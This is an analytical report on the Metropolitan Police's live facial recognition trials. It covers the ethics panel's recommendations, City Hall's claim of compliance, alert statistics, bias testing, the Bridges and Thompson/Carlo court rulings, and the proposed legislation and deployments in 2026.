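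The remaining recommendation, on future decisions and public engagement, was a condition of continuing the trials, and the Met only partly fulfilled it. Galopin and Nelson described a board to govern all use of LFR and an advisory group, set up that month, to consult regulators and other interested parties. After the tenth trial, the Met would evaluate the results, have an independent authority accredit them and then hold a public consultation. They did not say what results would lead the Met to adopt or abandon LFR. Holding the consultation last was also hard to reconcile with one of the Biometrics Commissioner's principles, which called on the police to consult people about trials while planning them.

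The Met's public engagement was limited. Senior officers said they had set up a "stakeholder group", probably the advisory group, that included Liberty and Big Brother Watch. Liberty told Fussey and Murray that it did not consider itself a member. At Stratford, officers claimed that LFR reassured the community and cited a "Community Impact Assessment". The planners later said they had compiled it from police statistics and general intelligence about the area, without consulting residents. Porter, the Surveillance Camera Commissioner, had advised the Met to prepare communities as the police do before a sensitive counter-terrorism operation, by first approaching MPs, councillors, businesses and residents' groups. He told Fussey and Murray that he had seen no rigorous evidence that the Met had done so.

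### City Hall's claim of compliance

After the July deployment, the Met did not use LFR again until 17 December 2018, in Soho. The Met therefore had almost five months to complete the work Balhatchet had promised to finish in July.

On 29 May 2019, when the panel published its final report, the Mayor of London's *Ethics Panel sets out future framework for facial recognition software* (2019) stated that the Met had "already incorporated" the July 2018 recommendations into its use of LFR. As evidence, City Hall said the Met had published information about the trials on its website, told Londoners what the software was meant to do, and let the panel observe and comment on later trials.

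The website is good evidence that the Met followed one recommendation, although the information was not always current. The Met carried out half of another by telling Londoners what the software was for, but the panel had also wanted it to explain why the public needed to take part. Letting the panel watch allowed useful scrutiny, but this was not among the seven recommendations in City Hall's summary, and the panel was not one of the commissioners it had told the Met to work with.

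City Hall could also have cited the legal mandate, which would have supported its claim about the panel's most important demand. It said nothing about the choice of sites, how the Met would make future decisions, or people who declined to be scanned. Officers at some deployments had treated avoiding the cameras as suspicious. Linden had promised to make sure the Met carried out the recommendations, so City Hall was partly vouching for its own oversight.

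## Did later evidence and court rulings bear out the panel's concerns?

The panel's legal concerns have the clearest support. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that another force's rules on LFR left too much to officers' discretion, and the Met's rules during the trials had been at least as loose. The panel's worry about testing on the public also looks well founded, because most of the people officers stopped at the later trials were not the people they were looking for. There is less evidence on whether the panel was right about bias.

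### Alerts and stops at the last six trials

Fussey and Murray watched the last six of the Met's ten deployments in full, starting with Stratford in June 2018. They sat in the control rooms, talked to officers on the street, and attended briefings and debriefings. They sent the Met a draft so it could correct errors and reply, but it chose not to respond.

The system raised 46 alerts about 45 people, and the researchers treated 42 of the alerts as eligible for analysis.

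| What happened after the alert | Alerts | Share of the 42 |
|---|---|---|
| Officers judged the match not credible | 16 | 38% |
| Officers tried to stop the person but lost them in the crowd | 4 | 10% |
| Officers stopped the person, who was not the one on the watchlist | 14 | 33% |
| Officers stopped the person, who was the one on the watchlist | 8 | 19% |

Officers found 26 of the 42 alerts credible and stopped 22 people, 8 of whom had been correctly matched. The system was therefore right in at least 19 per cent of cases, far better than the 2 per cent in figures the Met had disclosed by May 2018. The true share may be a little higher, because nobody checked the identity of the four people who got away or the 16 whose matches officers rejected. If all four who got away had been correctly matched, the share would be 29 per cent.

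The Met had defended its early results by saying that officers checked each alert before acting. If officers at these six trials were right to reject those 16 matches, there were at least 30 false alerts, and they caught only about half. On the day of the 2017 Carnival for which police gave figures, they had caught about 30 out of 35. The software's later mistakes may have been harder to spot, but Fussey and Murray also describe a "presumption to intervene", meaning that officers leaned towards stopping the person.

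The Met had to assemble its watchlists by hand from several old databases, and some entries were out of date, so even a correct match could flag someone for a bad reason. The system occasionally flagged people over serious offences that the courts had already dealt with, and officers then arrested them for more minor ones. Fussey and Murray thought the lesser offences alone were unlikely to have put these people on the watchlist.

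Software can produce a high share of false alerts, like the 98 per cent figure from 2018, while wrongly flagging very few of the faces it scans. Suppose the six trials scanned 50,000 faces between them. That total is invented but plausible, since Holgate and Farbey (2026), in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis*, a High Court judgment on the Met's current policy, quote police evidence that about 97 faces a minute passed a camera at a west London shopping centre in 2024. The thirty false alerts would then be 0.06 per cent of the faces scanned, or roughly one in 1,700, but 71 per cent of the 42 alerts. A police force and a campaign group could therefore truthfully quote very different figures for the same trials.

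The 14 people whom officers stopped by mistake are the strongest support for the panel's view that the Met should have tried volunteers first.

### Consent

Fussey and Murray list the difficulty of obtaining people's consent among their main concerns. Some officers treated avoiding the cameras as suspicious, so the assurance the panel wanted would have been of little use unless officers on the street followed it.

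Research consent mostly stopped being an issue when the trials ended, because police do not normally seek consent for their operations, but the public still has to be notified. The Met's current policy, adopted in September 2024, provides for announcements on the force's website and social media and for signs at the site. These give people a chance to stay away, though doing so can mean missing events they would otherwise attend. *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* (Page, 2026) reports that Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, told the High Court she had avoided protests and public events because of LFR.

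### Public support and the final report

The panel's final report, published on 29 May 2019, drew on a survey of more than 1,000 Londoners, weighted to represent the city. Just over 57 per cent thought police use of LFR was acceptable, rising to around 83 per cent when it was used to search for serious offenders. Half said the technology would make them feel safer, and more than a third raised concerns about privacy, according to the Mayor of London.

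The panel was right that public support could not be taken for granted, but there was more of it than the campaigners' protests might have suggested, and it depended heavily on whom the police were looking for. The Met could not fairly cite the 83 per cent figure as support for its trials, because its watchlists had included people wanted only for questioning and its documents set no minimum seriousness for the offence. The panel had also feared that trust would suffer in some communities, and a single figure for London does not show any differences between them.

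The final report recommended that the police use LFR only if they could meet five conditions:

- The benefits to public safety are great enough to outweigh any potential public distrust.
- There is evidence that using the technology will not produce gender or racial bias in policing operations.
- Someone assesses and authorises each deployment as necessary and proportionate for a specific policing purpose.
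- Operators are trained to understand the risks and know that they are accountable.
- The Met and MOPAC both develop strict guidelines that balance the benefits against the intrusion on the public.

The new conditions went well beyond the 2018 recommendations, which were mostly about explaining the trials. The Met could have followed all of those recommendations while using an unproven or biased system. Under the new conditions, it should not use a system that failed on bias or proportionality. The panel also gave MOPAC some of the work and wrote 14 questions for the Met to consider before trying any new technology.

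The conditions are vague where a decision has to be made, though. The panel did not say how much benefit would outweigh distrust, and it left the Met to judge its own readiness. It recommended that the police hold no further trials until they had fully reviewed two independent technical evaluations and were "confident" that they could meet the conditions. It did not want a ban, writing that the ethical issues "do not amount to reasons not to use LFR at all".

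Linden promised that the panel's recommendations would be addressed before the Met used the technology again. The force began full operational use in January 2020, eight months after the final report.

### Bias

Kaya Comer-Schwartz, who now holds Linden's post as deputy mayor, gave City Hall's view of the evidence in a letter of 9 April 2026 replying to Garbett's report. She relied on tests by the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's national measurement institute. She wrote that City Hall is "assured" by the laboratory's report that, at the setting the Met uses, the technology "does lead to statistically significant bias" by gender and race. The word "not" is almost certainly missing, since a finding of bias would not be reassuring and Comer-Schwartz goes on to say she is satisfied with the Met's controls.

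Even with the missing word restored, the assurance applies only at the Met's chosen setting. At a looser setting, differences between groups that were not visible before may appear among the extra false alerts, so the Met would need new evidence if it loosened the setting.

The lack of a statistically significant difference between ethnic groups also doesn't show that the software is fair. A strict setting produces few false alerts, which is good for the public but makes unfairness hard to detect. If a test with equal numbers of black and white participants yielded six false alerts, five of them for black people, the difference would not be statistically significant, because fair software would produce a split at least that lopsided more than a fifth of the time. Larger tests make such differences easier to detect, as do records of real deployments if they include the ethnicity of the people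 wrongly flagged.

The panel's second condition also covers bias in "policing operations", only part of which can be tested in a laboratory. Laboratory tests cannot show whether the police send the cameras disproportionately to black neighbourhoods, or how officers treat people after an alert.

The best-known recent error shows how much depends on the officers. On 23 February 2024, near London Bridge, the system matched Shaun Thompson, a black community worker, with his brother, who was on the watchlist. Holgate and Farbey record that officers doubted the match but still questioned him and made him prove who he was. The officers threatened to arrest him when he refused to give fingerprints. The mismatch is understandable because the men are brothers, and one case can't establish an error rate. But although human checking raised doubts about the match, as it is supposed to, the officers did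 not act on them.

### The Court of Appeal's ruling in *Bridges*

No court has ruled on the Met's trials. The closest case is *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police*, a challenge to the other British force then testing LFR. The High Court sided with the police in 2019, but in 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had breached the right to private life because its use of the technology was not "in accordance with the law".

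The judges accepted that the police had the power to use LFR, but found that rules were missing on whom the police could look for and where they could use it, which they called the "who question" and the "where question". The force could clearly look for suspects or people wanted on a warrant, but it could also look for "other persons where intelligence is required", which might mean almost anyone. None of its documents gave criteria for choosing locations. Data protection law and the national code on surveillance cameras did not supply the missing rules, so too much depended on the judgement of individual officers.

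The Met's trials had the same faults. Its Cenotaph watchlist was made up of people not wanted for arrest, its two documents of July 2018 differed on whom it was looking for, and its reasons for choosing Stratford were in a separate operational document. A court applying *Bridges* to those trials would very probably have found against the Met. That supports the panel's finding that the legal basis was unclear, and largely supports Fussey and Murray's prediction that a court might find the trials unlawful.

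The later record does not support everything the panel argued. The panel had doubted that the common law was an adequate basis for LFR, but the courts accepted it as a source of police power, provided that published rules limited how officers used the technology. The panel had also thought the trials might fail the test of necessity. In *Bridges*, the Court of Appeal rejected the argument that the deployments were disproportionate. It considered the effect on a passer-by who was not on the watchlist and was not stopped to be negligible, and said that this effect did not carry more weight because many other people were in the same position. That reasoning weakens objections based mainly on the number of people scanned, but it does not apply to the 14 people whom officers stopped at the Met's trials.

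The Court of Appeal also found that South Wales Police had breached its equality duty by not doing enough to find out whether the software was biased. The panel's 2019 condition on bias was therefore close to what the law already required.

### The 2026 ruling on the Met's policy

Thompson and Carlo brought their case against the Met in May 2024. The force had by then decided to review its policy, and it accepted that parts of it were unclear and might seem more permissive than it intended. It replaced the policy that September and later paid Thompson a settlement. The case went ahead only against the new policy, so no court decided whether the one in force when officers stopped Thompson was lawful.

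This policy is far more detailed than anything the Met had in 2018. It allows LFR at hotspots for crime or missing persons, in security operations at major events or critical infrastructure, and where specific intelligence suggests that someone the police may look for will be at a particular place. Each of these uses has its own rules about who may be on the watchlist, and a senior officer must judge every deployment proportionate.

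To find crime hotspots, the Met divides London into hexagons 400 metres across. A hexagon qualifies if its crime rate, or the rate at which its crime is rising, is in the top quarter for the local police command area. At least a quarter of each command area is therefore eligible, and up to half could be, however safe the area is by London standards. Officers may also use "operational experience" to decide what counts as a hotspot.

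The claimants argued that this still let the police use live facial recognition in almost any busy place. Holgate and Farbey rejected the claim on 21 April 2026. They held that a broad power can be lawful if clear rules govern its use. They understood "operational experience" to mean the Met's collective, evidence-based knowledge, not an officer's hunch. They found that the policy answered both questions from *Bridges*.

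The Met won on whether its rules are clear enough to prevent arbitrary decisions, an issue close to the panel's first concern. Nobody disputed that the public could find and understand the policy, which the Met had published six years after the panel asked it to set out how it would decide where and when to use LFR. The ruling settles much less about the panel's other concerns. According to the High Court's *Press Summary* (2026), the claimants did not challenge the policy's proportionality or rely on the equality duty. The judges called the claimants' submissions on discrimination "thin" and said they could not find the policy unlawful on that basis. Page calls this a missed opportunity.

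The judges also did not decide whether the Met follows its policy. Its watchlists in 2023 and 2024 held between about 10,000 and 17,000 names, compared with 306 at Stratford in July 2018. Two were the same size, and the judges agreed that the Met might have used one list at two different places. That would be hard to reconcile with drawing up a list for each deployment, but the judges could not reach a conclusion because the claimants had not prepared their case on that point.

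Thompson said he intended to appeal. By 30 April, Big Brother Watch was asking supporters to help pay for the appeal (*Facial recognition fight is NOT over*, 2026).

### The proposed law

The government now agrees with the panel that the rules are unclear. In 2019 ministers insisted that the existing framework was enough. On 4 November 2026, the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* described the legal requirements as "a vast patchwork system" and promised a specific law. The police would have to use facial recognition proportionately and on the basis of intelligence, and independent testers would have to check the technology for bias by age, gender and race.

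Under the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), a new watchdog would take over and expand the work of the existing oversight bodies. In extreme cases it could ask a court to stop a force from using the technology. This would be a real change, because none of the regulators the Met named in 2018 had been clearly responsible for deciding whether a trial should go ahead. The test for deploying LFR looks less demanding, because officers would need to believe that wanted people "could be present in an area", which is true of most busy streets in London.

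MOPAC had sent the government its own views, informed by advice from the panel. Comer-Schwartz writes that MOPAC welcomed the plan for a law and a regulator, and asked for national standards for testing reliability and bias, and for independent scrutiny of how forces authorise deployments. It also asked the government to agree a threshold of "serious harm" for using intrusive tools. This threshold would bring the law closer to the use that 83 per cent of Londoners had supported. The Met's current policy is broader and allows people to be put on a hotspot watchlist for theft, property damage and immigration offences, among others.

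The plans still lack detail. William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed them on 17 November. But in his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), he asked how the law would measure necessity and proportionality, who would judge whether a technology was acceptable, and whether the watchdog would have enough money. The government had not yet introduced the Police Reform Bill, which is to contain the new rules.

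### Use in London in late 2026

The Met has moved from vans to static cameras on street furniture, which it piloted in Croydon, south London, from October 2025 to March 2026. People passed the cameras more than 470,000 times and the police made 173 arrests, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). That is about one arrest for every 2,700 passes. The Met reported that crime in the area fell by 10.5 per cent compared with the year before, but without a comparison with similar areas it is impossible to say how much the cameras contributed.

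In June 2026 the force planned to install static cameras in the West End and Soho by the end of the year. Crow's Nest's *Met Police deploys live facial recognition* (2026), a newsletter that summarises press reports, lists plans for "permanent" cameras on Oxford Street in December. SC Media describes static cameras as temporarily mounted on structures such as lampposts, so "permanent" may be an overstatement. Either way, the High Court's ruling gives less legal support for these cameras than for the Met's vans, because the judges declined to consider how far the policy could apply to permanent systems.

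The Met began its LFR trials at the Notting Hill Carnival and used the technology there again in August 2025. At the 2026 Carnival, according to the Home Office, the police used facial recognition to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven of them for breaching court orders or the rules on notifying the police. The police wanted to check on the other 79, and the Home Office reports no breach by any of them.

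In November 2026 the Met began another trial on the public. Big Brother Watch (2026) reports that 100 officers are testing handheld facial recognition on London's streets, and objects that officers can scan people without their consent.
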